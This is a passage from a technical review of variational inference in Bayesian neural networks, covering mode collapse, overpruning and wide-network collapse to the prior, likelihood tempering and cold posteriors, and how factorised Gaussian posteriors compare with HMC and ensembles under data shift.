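Ten equally good components therefore raise the ELBO by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, over a single component. The best mixture weights are proportional to exp(ELBOₖ), where ELBOₖ is the ELBO of component k alone, so a component that is 20 nats worse than another should get about two billionths of its weight. On 50,000 training images, 20 nats is a difference of 0.0004 per image. Giving equal weight to separately trained variational networks is a sensible way to get diverse predictions, but the resulting ensemble is far from the mixture that maximises the ELBO.

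Training the components together does not reliably cover the modes either. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies a target with two Gaussian peaks and a q that is also a mixture of two Gaussians. Although q could match the target exactly, gradient descent on the reverse KL can still move both components onto one peak. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) analyses a similar problem and shows that flattening the target with a high temperature, then cooling on a suitable schedule, prevents this even when collapse is otherwise unavoidable. Neither analysis covers a neural network.

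Separate training runs avoid the problem, but computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of runs. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), using more than five networks brings diminishing returns.

### Are the modes really separate?

Some evidence suggests that the peaks are less isolated than they appear. The loss rises sharply on the straight line between two independently trained networks, but researchers have found curved paths along which it stays low. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant along it while the predictions changed. Although the two solutions belong to one connected region, a Gaussian around one would still miss the functions at the other.

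In *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023) asked whether the rise on the straight line comes from copies that differ only in the order of their hidden units. They trained pairs of factorised Gaussians from different seeds, then reordered the hidden units of one to match the other. Their algorithm reorders one layer at a time to bring the means and standard deviations of the two as close together as possible, and repeats this until nothing changes. They then interpolated the means and standard deviations in steps from one Gaussian to the other, and averaged the predictions of networks drawn at each step.

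Without matching, the predictions became much worse in the middle of the path. Matching removed this barrier for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost removed it for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Rossi and colleagues conjecture that all variational solutions are connected in this way once one accounts for reordering. If so, many of the apparent modes are reordered copies of one another.

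Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, examined the same paths in ResNet-20 at up to 32 times its normal width, without matching the units. As the network widened, the barrier shrank for the network at the mean weights but stayed large for the average of 128 sampled networks. At 32 times the normal width, sampling reduced accuracy at the midpoint by 54 percentage points more than at the ends.

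They traced this to the size of the signal in each layer. In wide networks, each endpoint's weights respond almost only to the features of their own network. At the midpoint, each set of weights is halved and responds to only part of its input, so the squared output per unit of squared input falls to about a quarter. The noise from sampling the weights does not fall, so it is about four times as large relative to the signal. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint, with a smaller reduction elsewhere on the path, cut the barrier from 1.59 to 0.72 nats at 32 times the width.

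The standard deviations in these networks depended little on the data. In control runs at 16 times the width, the median standard deviation was within 0.1% of its value after training on the KL term alone. Ryum and Kang acknowledge that a q whose standard deviations had adapted to the data might behave differently. Their result does show that a low barrier between mean weights is not enough to conclude that two variational posteriors belong to one region.

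### How many functions remain

*Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) takes a more direct approach for small tanh networks. It removes the symmetric copies by mapping every posterior sample to one standard ordering and sign of the hidden units, then counts the modes that remain. In one experiment a single mode remained, which a local approximation could cover. In another, three remained, each representing a different hypothesis about the data. The number of distinct functions therefore depends on the problem, even for networks this small.

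Larger networks probably have many more modes. Laurent and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 1,000 independently trained ResNet-18 networks and found no two that made nearly the same predictions. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also finds several predictive modes that symmetries do not explain, among functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. It leaves open whether matching the units would put these modes in one basin (a single connected low-loss region), but such a basin would still contain functions that disagree away from the training data.

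Counting modes is also difficult in principle when a network has surplus units, because the isolated copies of a mode then merge into the continuous sets that Rügamer describes. Each surplus unit adds a dimension to these sets.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) tested whether an ensemble needs separate basins. Ensembles confined to one basin were clearly worse than ordinary deep ensembles, and their members became less diverse as they were more tightly connected. But a single-basin ensemble of convolutional networks performed almost as well as a deep ensemble when its members were trained to imitate networks from other basins. One basin can therefore contain nearly all the useful diversity, although the only method that found it required training the other networks first.

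## Why wide networks fall back to the prior, and what tempering repairs

A factorised Gaussian is too confident when it misses other modes or the uncertainty in a gap in the data. In a wide network, it can instead keep so much uncertainty that it barely fits the data. In the linear regression that Odgers and colleagues studied, the best factorised q still had the right mean, and only its predictive variance returned to the prior. A network can lose the mean as well, because its output depends on products of weights from different layers. The KL term causes both failures because it sums over all the weights while the amount of data stays the same.

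### Overpruning

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, noticed the problem when richer families of q gave worse predictions. They fitted networks with 50 tanh units to six UCI regression datasets, using Gaussians with fixed variances, with learned variances (ordinary MFVI) and with a full covariance matrix within each layer. Each family contains the one before it. The table gives the average test log-likelihood on three of the datasets, where higher is better:

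| Family of q | Boston housing | Concrete | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variances | −2.54 | −3.07 | −0.70 |
| Learned variances | −2.62 | −3.00 | −1.00 |
| Full covariance per layer | −2.89 | −3.24 | −2.26 |

Some of the loss from full covariances may come from noisier training, because Trippe and Turner could not use local reparameterisation with them. The gap between fixed and learned variances is clear only on the yacht data.

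Trippe and Turner examined the MFVI network for the Boston data. In 39 of its 50 units, the output weight was close to zero with a tiny variance, and the incoming weights had returned to the prior. They call this overpruning. When the output weight is this close to zero, the incoming weights barely affect the predictions, so they can match the prior and add nothing to the KL term. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and an active unit needs every incoming weight to have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each incoming weight then adds at least 1.8 nats to the KL term, or at least 25 in total for 13 inputs and a bias. Pruning the unit by setting its output weight to mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 adds only about 4 nats.

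Bad optimisation does not explain the result. Trippe and Turner drew a network from the prior, generated data from it and started q at the true weights with small variances. Training still pruned many of the units, though it pruned fewer when there were more data. With few observations, the exact posterior should be very broad over most output weights, whereas q was concentrated at zero. On the Boston data, the fit to the training set improved at first and then got worse, so the model underfitted. Trippe and Turner suggest that the same defect may explain the pruning results of Blundell and colleagues, who removed 98% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

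### Why width makes it worse

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, in some networks, the whole predictive distribution of the best factorised Gaussian converges to the prior predictive as the width M grows, whatever the data. The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian noise, no output bias, an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a), as with tanh) and a prior scaled to give a sensible infinite-width limit.

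The argument has three steps:

1. The optimal q has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, and the KL term of the prior is zero. So KL(q ‖ prior) cannot exceed the improvement in expected log-likelihood over the prior. That improvement has a limit that depends on the data but not on the width.
2. The KL term contains half the sum of the squared weight means, so this sum is limited too. With an odd activation, a hidden unit whose incoming weights have mean zero has an average output of zero. The network's mean output therefore depends on the products of the weight means in successive layers. The factor 1/√M in front of the output then makes it shrink at least as fast as 1/√M. A longer version of the argument covers the variance.
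3. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance at the training inputs. Both approach their prior values, so q gains nothing over the prior, and its KL term must go to zero.

The theorem concerns the q that maximises the ELBO, so it is consistent with the proof that two hidden layers can represent any mean and variance function. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance converge.

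The guarantees are too loose for networks of ordinary width. With one hidden layer, the mean output differs from zero by at most (2/3) · KL · √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/M), where M is the width and D is the number of inputs. If the KL term is 100 nats, the bound guarantees a difference below 0.01 near the origin only for widths above about 44 million. In an experiment with two observations, −1 and +1, the difference was about 0.01 at a width of 1,000. On real and synthetic datasets, the error of tanh networks rose steadily with width.

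The theorem requires odd activations. Under the prior, a ReLU unit with one input and a bias has a nonzero average output of 0.40 · √(1 + x²). Giving every output weight a mean of 1/√M makes the network's mean output equal to this curve and adds M · (1/M)/2, or half a nat, to the KL term at any width. If the data lie on such a curve, the optimal q keeps that mean output, and Coker and colleagues confirmed this in a network about four million units wide. On the two-observation dataset, however, an equally wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior. Wider ReLU networks generally fitted their other datasets worse, but it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

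The collapse depends on how the output is scaled. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) divides the sum over hidden units by M instead of √M, and proves that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units then collapse too, under squared error or the usual classification loss. With this scaling, each output weight would need a mean of 1 to produce the ReLU curve, which adds M/2 nats to the KL divergence from the prior.

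### A linear network worked through

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, derive the collapse exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity. With one input, the network is

f(x) = Σ bₘaₘx,

where the sum runs over M hidden units. The prior variance is 1 for each aₘ and 1/M for each bₘ, so the slope, w = Σ aₘbₘ, has prior variance 1 at every width. Suppose there are n = 20 observations with noise variance σ² = 1, the squared inputs average 1, and the least-squares slope R is also 1. Write α = n/σ² = 20. As the width grows, the exact posterior for the slope approaches a Gaussian with mean α/(α + 1) = 0.95 and variance 1/(α + 1) = 0.048.

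Under a factorised q, the mean slope w is the sum of the products of the means of aₘ and bₘ. If one unit supplies all of it with means μₐ and μ_b, the KL term rises by (μₐ² + Mμ_b²)/2, which is at least √M · |w|. Dividing the slope among several units does not reduce this bound. The expected log-likelihood rises by at most αR|w|, which is 20|w| here. When M > 400, every non-zero mean slope therefore lowers the ELBO, so at the optimum no unit contributes to the slope. With d inputs the condition is M > α²‖R‖²/d.

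For narrower networks, Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that at most one unit has non-zero means, which is overpruning in its most extreme form. Solving their optimality conditions for this example gives the following mean slopes:

| Hidden units | 1 | 25 | 100 | 225 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slope under q | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |

At 400 units, the predictive variance at x = 1 is 0.91, about 19 times the exact value of 0.048.

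The exact posterior can fit the data because it keeps a very small correlation between the two weights in each unit. Flipping the signs of both aₘ and bₘ changes neither the likelihood nor the prior, so both weights have a posterior mean of exactly zero. The slope comes entirely from their covariance, which is 0.95/M. With 400 units, the correlation in each pair is about 0.05, and all 400 correlations together add about 0.45 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. A factorised q would need 19 nats for the same slope.

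The width at which the mean is lost grows with the square of the number of observations. With 50,000 observations and everything else unchanged, it would be 2.5 billion units, so a total loss of the mean is mainly a danger when data are scarce. The variance returns to the prior at a much smaller width, once M is well above α.

### How much tempering each moment requires

Likelihood tempering multiplies the KL term by a temperature T below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa ask how quickly T must fall as the network widens, using schedules T = τ/Mᶜ with constants τ and c. Tempering reduces the KL increase for a mean slope to T√M · |w|, while the gain in expected log-likelihood stays at 20|w|. The mean can therefore recover when T is proportional to 1/√M.

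The variance needs stronger tempering. The output weight of an inactive unit has a variance of about 1/M, so the data add only about α/M to the precision of the incoming weight, whose prior precision is 1. Tempering raises the added precision to α/(MT), which stays noticeable in a wide network only if T is proportional to 1/M.

The limits for the example, as M grows, are:

| Temperature | Mean slope | Predictive variance at x = 1 |
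|---|---|---|
| c below 1/2, including T = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T = 0.95/√M | 0.95 | 1 |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 1.22/M | 1 | 0.048 |
| c above 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, no tempering | 0.95 | 0.048 |

No single schedule recovers both the mean and the variance. A schedule that gets the variance right moves the mean past the exact answer to the least-squares slope, as if there were no prior. The error is small here because 20 observations determine the slope well. In Zhang and Randrianarisoa's simulation, which had noisier data, the exact mean at the test input was 1.03 and the least-squares prediction was 2.05. They also used widths of up to 268 million and found that the variance approached its limit very slowly for values of c near 1.

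All these results describe the best possible q. They leave open whether gradient descent finds it, and whether non-linear or deeper networks have the same two thresholds.

### Giving the data more weight

Two earlier recommendations also make T proportional to 1/M. Huix and colleagues set the KL weight proportional to the number of observations divided by the number of hidden units, which balances the likelihood and KL terms under their scaling. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, multiply the expected log-likelihood by the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. Their q is simpler than a factorised Gaussian because all the weights share one variance.

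Harvey and colleagues proved, for regression on fixed random features, that maximising the ordinary ELBO returns this shared variance to the prior variance as the number of features grows, and that their weighting prevents this. They also adapted an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, with more than a million weights, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The q that maximised the ordinary ELBO classified 28.6% of test images correctly, and the q from the weighted objective 87.3%. The less accurate q had the higher ordinary ELBO across a range of prior variances, so its poor accuracy was due to the objective itself.

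This may explain why Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they learned the prior by minimising the free energy. With the weighted objective, Harvey and colleagues could learn the prior variances during training without a validation set. Their search took 2.2 hours on the full CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 88.5 hours for a grid search of ordinary networks, and reached comparable accuracy. But predictions from the mean weights alone were about as accurate as averages over ten samples, and in their regression example q underestimated the variance far from the data. The evidence therefore supports the method more for tuning networks than for estimating uncertainty.

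### Cold posteriors and their competing explanations

Cooling, unlike likelihood tempering, sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood, so in linear regression it leaves the exact posterior mean unchanged. In the wide linear network, it multiplies the penalty on a slope and the gain from fitting the data by the same factor, 1/T, so above 400 units the best slope stays at zero, the wrong value, at every temperature. The variance still shrinks, so a very cold q would predict zero with great confidence.

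*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) made cold posteriors a subject of debate. The samples came from following minibatch gradients with added noise, a method that does not restrict the posterior to a factorised Gaussian or any other shape. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the samples at T = 1 predicted worse than a network trained with SGD. Samples below T = 0.1 predicted much better than those at T = 1, and they still beat SGD at T = 0.0001. A film-review classifier did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that variational papers had been using KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

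If the model is right and inference is exact, T = 1 should be best on average, so something must be wrong with the inference, the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues tested each:

- **Inference.** On small networks with data generated from the model itself, their sampler agreed with HMC and T = 1 was best. Changing the minibatch size for the larger networks did not remove the effect.
- **Likelihood.** Data augmentation and batch normalisation do not correspond to a proper likelihood. The effect remained in a modified ResNet without such features, though they call this experiment slightly inconclusive.
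- **Prior.** Networks drawn from the standard Gaussian prior tended to assign the same few classes to every image, which is a poor description of what anyone believes about image classifiers. But no other variance for the Gaussian removed the effect. The best temperature also fell as networks became deeper or wider.

Later work has not settled on one cause of the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues, who used full HMC, attributed the effect in their experiments largely to data augmentation. Another proposal is that curation causes it, because benchmark datasets leave out ambiguous images and so have less noisy labels than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its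 own. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits. A factorised q that has fallen back towards the prior also underfits, so the approximation is another possible cause.

In the most direct test of the approximation, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers on three datasets without data augmentation, using seven inference methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Within each method, the accuracy curves for Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors nearly coincided, while the differences between methods were much larger. Bayes by Backprop and IVON improved markedly with cooling but were still the weakest methods at their best temperatures.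 Ensembles whose members repel one another during training depended less on temperature, and some were almost unaffected by it.

Every method used the same datasets and priors, so the strong effect in the two factorised methods probably comes largely from the approximation. Other causes remain possible, since Wenzel and colleagues saw a large effect without factorising the posterior. The result on priors is also narrow, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior and changed only its family. They also chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may not suit the uncertainty estimates.

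### Which posterior a tempered q approximates

Maximising the tempered ELBO finds the q closest to the posterior that would follow from seeing every observation 1/T times. In regression with Gaussian noise, this is also the exact posterior of a model with noise variance Tσ², so one can defend tempering as a change of model. This defence is harder in classification, because raising class probabilities to a power above 1 makes them add up to less than 1, so they no longer form a distribution over the labels. Wilson and Izmailov argued that a change of likelihood could turn a cold posterior into an ordinary one, but Wenzel and colleagues replied that the argument is wrong.

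In the wide linear network, q is not close to the tempered posterior either. At T = 1.22/M, the exact tempered posterior shrinks to a single slope as M grows, while the variance of q settles at 0.048. This matches the variance of the original, untempered posterior only because the tempered posterior is far too narrow, q is far too wide for it, and the two errors cancel. The objective does not ensure that they cancel, which requires the correct τ. That value depends on the noise, the number of observations and the number of inputs, and nobody can compute it in a real network.

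Under the rule of Harvey and colleagues, the temperature depends on the size of the dataset, so that the total weight on the data equals the number of network weights however many examples there are. If the prior and noise variance stay fixed, the example's predictive variance at x = 1 settles at 0.25 with either 20 or 2,000 observations, while the exact value falls from 0.048 to 0.0005. The rule of Huix and colleagues has the same property, and they warn that the resulting q does not concentrate as observations accumulate and is therefore unrelated to the model's usual posterior. Such a q can still predict well, but its variance no longer measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

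## Performance under data shift

Weight uncertainty should be most useful when test inputs differ from the training data, as with blurred photographs or objects from outside the training classes. The linear theory suggests that a factorised Gaussian will be too uncertain on familiar inputs and too confident in directions that the training data did not cover. Results for real networks are mixed, partly because researchers use four different measures and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

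### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right. Most classifiers lose accuracy under shift regardless of how they treat their weights, so the other measures show whether their reported uncertainty rises to match.

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it gives its predicted class a probability of 80%. That probability is its confidence. For N predictions grouped by confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

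ECE = Σ (nₛ/N) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|,

where nₛ is the number of predictions in group s. Suppose a network classifies 100 images. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right, and it is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A classifier can have a very low ECE without learning anything, as one of the IVON networks did, and the Brier score closes this loophole. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the classes. With ten equally common classes, a perfect prediction scores 0 and an even guess scores 0.9.

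The data have no labels for the correct predictive variance, so checking it directly requires a reference such as HMC. In regression, a variance that is far too small also makes the log-likelihood very poor, as it did for MFVI on the gap splits. For classifiers, researchers usually report how much the sampled networks disagree, or the entropy of their average prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. This entropy also rises when the image itself is ambiguous, so it does not measure weight uncertainty alone.

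Accuracy and calibration do not apply to foreign inputs, which belong to none of the training classes. The usual test mixes them with familiar inputs and ranks everything by an uncertainty score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a network whose variances are all ten times too small can still have a perfect AUROC.

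### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under data shift. They trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on increasingly shifted data. They made 80 shifted versions of each of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. They also rotated and translated MNIST digits, and randomised a growing share of the categorical features in 37 million records of online adverts.

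They compared MFVI, which they call stochastic variational inference, with an ordinary network, dropout kept on for predictions, an ensemble of ten networks, and versions of MFVI and dropout that affect only the last layer. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's scores by one number chosen to make its predictions well calibrated on held-out clean data. This is unrelated to tempering a posterior.

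MFVI did best on MNIST. It had the lowest accuracy on the clean digits, but its Brier score under heavy shift was much better than the other methods'. It was also the least confident method and was rarely wrong with high confidence. On notMNIST, which contains images of letters, its entropy was higher than that of most other methods. But a network that is unsure about everything would produce similar results, and factorised Gaussian posteriors tend to be too uncertain on familiar inputs. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that MFVI's uncertainty increased specifically on unfamiliar inputs.

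On larger images, ensembles did best. The table gives the median scores over the corrupted test sets, where lower is better, and the calibration error that a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 ECE, worst quarter | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
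| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| MFVI | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| MFVI, last layer only | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

MFVI halved the ordinary network's calibration error on CIFAR-10, but Ovadia and colleagues had given weight distributions to only one layer in each residual branch. They had also removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function and carefully tuned the initial values. Restricting MFVI to the last layer brought almost no benefit. Their claim that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling holds for calibration but not for the Brier score on ImageNet, where dropout did worse than the ordinary network. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly shifted data but lost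 much of its advantage as the shift grew.

Ovadia and colleagues found MFVI difficult to get working on ImageNet and on recurrent networks, and it failed on the advert data. Its Brier score there was 0.512 and its calibration error 0.254 at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of shift. About a quarter of the adverts led to clicks, so a network that always predicted "no click" with near-certainty would score about the same, and the MFVI network had probably learned to do only that.

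Networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or heavy shift, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty. But ensembles were far from reliable in a harder test on DNA sequences, where the classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria and the test data included 60 others. Even among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time.

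### How close the approximations come to HMC

The 2019 benchmark compared methods but had no reference for the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues supplied one for CIFAR-10 with HMC samples from a 20-layer network. They measured agreement, which is the share of test images for which a method predicts the same class as HMC, and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's. Total variation is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. For example, it is 0.2 between class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3).

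MFVI started from a network trained with SGD and averaged 50 samples, and the ensemble had 50 members. SGLD is a cheap sampler that follows minibatch gradients with added noise. The figures for HMC compare one chain with the other two:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
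| Ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

If the distance between HMC's own chains is the closest match one can expect, MFVI closed a little under half of the gap between a single network and HMC on clean test images, and the ensemble, which took 50 training runs, closed about two thirds. MFVI was also more confident than HMC on these images and better calibrated, because HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy.

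On corrupted images, methods that matched HMC more closely were no longer more accurate. HMC was the most accurate method in the table on clean data and the least accurate on corrupted data. MFVI matched HMC's predictions least well of the four approaches that use more than one network, yet it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. A refined SGLD sampler agreed with HMC more than plain SGLD did (80.9%) but was less accurate (76.4%). Sharma and colleagues found that HMC chains often disagree on corrupted images, so HMC is also an uncertain reference here.

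HMC did better at detecting inputs from other datasets. Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of the CIFAR-10 network as the score and measured an AUROC of 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training set, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. The specialised Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, scored 0.991 on SVHN and 0.882 on CIFAR-100 without using a distribution over the weights.

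### Directions missing from the training data

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* why near-exact inference does so badly on corrupted images. In their first example, a strongly pixelated version of the CIFAR-10 test set, HMC was 44% accurate and an ordinary network 69%, although HMC was more than five points better on clean images.

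In the simplest case, a pixel near the edge of the MNIST image is black, with value zero, in every training example. A first-layer weight attached to that pixel always multiplies zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is exactly the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay drives the same weight to zero, because only the penalty affects it.

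A corruption that turns on these pixels changes the inputs to hidden units in a network drawn from the posterior, but not in the ordinary network. Suppose 100 of the pixels feed a hidden unit, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and the corruption sets all 100 pixels to 1. In a network drawn from the posterior, the unit's input then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1.

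In a linear model, these random changes would cancel on average over many draws, so the average prediction would stay the same and only the predictive variance would grow. With ReLU units they do not cancel. A unit whose input was 0 still outputs 0 in the ordinary network, but if the random changes add standard Gaussian noise ε to that input, the unit's average output is the mean of max(0, ε), which is 0.40. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that, in ReLU networks with bounded weights, if a dead pixel becomes bright enough, the class that a sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image, provided that the network's class scores are not nearly tied.

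The argument extends to every direction in which the training inputs never vary. If some weighted sum of the pixels is the same in every training image, the matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the relevant inputs are the small patches that the filters see. Izmailov and colleagues tested the argument by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise badly hurt the HMC network and barely affected the ordinary one. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

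This explains which corruptions do the most damage. Moving a digit sideways hardly changes the set of small patches in the image, so a convolutional Bayesian network still performs well. Random noise changes the patches in every direction. With a Laplace prior on the weights, a convolutional Bayesian network did no better than guessing on brightened or foggy MNIST digits, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Bayesian networks trained on MNIST and tested on greyscale SVHN digits scored almost 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network.

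Under the prior, a dead pixel could matter as much as any other, and the training data cannot rule this out, so the large predictive variance of HMC on corrupted images is correct for this model and not a sampling error. A larger variance therefore does not guarantee robustness. Changing the prior is more promising. Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is tiny, so that weights have almost no variance along directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior requires no labels. With it, HMC improved on most corruptions and became competitive with ensembles, though it still trailed an ordinary network on images with altered contrast. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 was less effective, since it helped with some kinds of noise but did worse on brightened and striped digits, with no significant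 improvement on average.

### Why a worse approximation can be more robust

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay drives the weights for the missing directions towards zero in every member. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random initial values and the ensemble would lose this protection.

A Gaussian q with a full covariance matrix lacks this protection. Izmailov and colleagues show that the best such q matches the prior in the missing directions, as the exact posterior does. A factorised Gaussian generally cannot do this, because a missing direction usually combines many weights. In the two-weight regression, the best factorised q has only a tenth of the exact variance in the missing direction. A corruption that moves an input in that direction therefore disturbs the predictions of q much less than those of the exact posterior.

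The error that makes MFVI overconfident away from the data thus also protects its accuracy. Odgers and colleagues found that a factorised posterior usually needs a higher temperature on shifted data to match the exact posterior. In these image networks, a closer match would probably have lowered the accuracy. The protection fails for dead pixels, because each missing direction is then a single weight and q can match its prior exactly.

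Izmailov and colleagues tested this with fully connected networks on corrupted MNIST digits:

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripes | Edges only | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| MFVI | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 63.3% | 69.5% |

MFVI was more accurate than HMC on every corruption, as the argument predicts, but less accurate than the ordinary network on noise. The argument does not explain why MFVI beat the ordinary network on brightness, stripes and edges. Brightening an image presumably lights up the dead pixels too, which should have hurt MFVI.

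The size of this benefit probably depends on the network and the data. It nearly disappears in the regression with 1,024 weights, where the best factorised q is almost as wide as the exact posterior in the missing directions.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of the early results on MFVI under shift come from small networks, or from networks in which only some layers had weight distributions. IVON now trains much larger networks, but recent studies have mostly tested whether these networks detect out-of-distribution inputs rather than how accurately they classify corrupted inputs.

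The most useful comparison appears in a paper about a different method. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, derive optimisers from possibility theory, an alternative to probability, and test them against IVON, dropout, last-layer Laplace, SWAG and SGD. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with handwritten characters as the foreign data, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the foreign data, and DenseNet-121, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the foreign data. The accuracy and calibration figures are for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

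| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | AUROC, characters | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.9% | 0.039 | 0.767 | 0.864 | 0.720 |
| IVON, mean weights | 89.2% | 0.045 | 0.787 | 0.830 | 0.702 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 89.9% | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.836 | 0.702 |
| Dropout | 92.3% | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.718 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 90.9% | 0.035 | 0.770 | 0.852 | not run |
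| SWAG | 91.8% | 0.009 | 0.731 | 0.879 | not run |

IVON detected out-of-distribution inputs better than SGD on the smallest task and worse on the other two. On CIFAR-100, averaging 64 samples improved IVON's calibration but left its AUROC unchanged, so the spread of q did not improve detection. Good calibration on in-distribution images also did not reliably predict good detection. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a quarter of SGD's calibration error but a slightly lower AUROC.

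These differences are small. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the AUROC for SVHN was between 0.007 and 0.024, so IVON's deficit of 0.028 relative to SGD is weak evidence at best. Singh and colleagues also took IVON's CIFAR settings from Shen and colleagues without retuning them, and their ResNet-20 was almost three points less accurate than the one in the original IVON experiments. A better-trained IVON network might have a higher AUROC. The possibilistic optimisers, which need only one forward pass per prediction, had an AUROC of about 0.73 on TinyImageNet, slightly above all the baselines.

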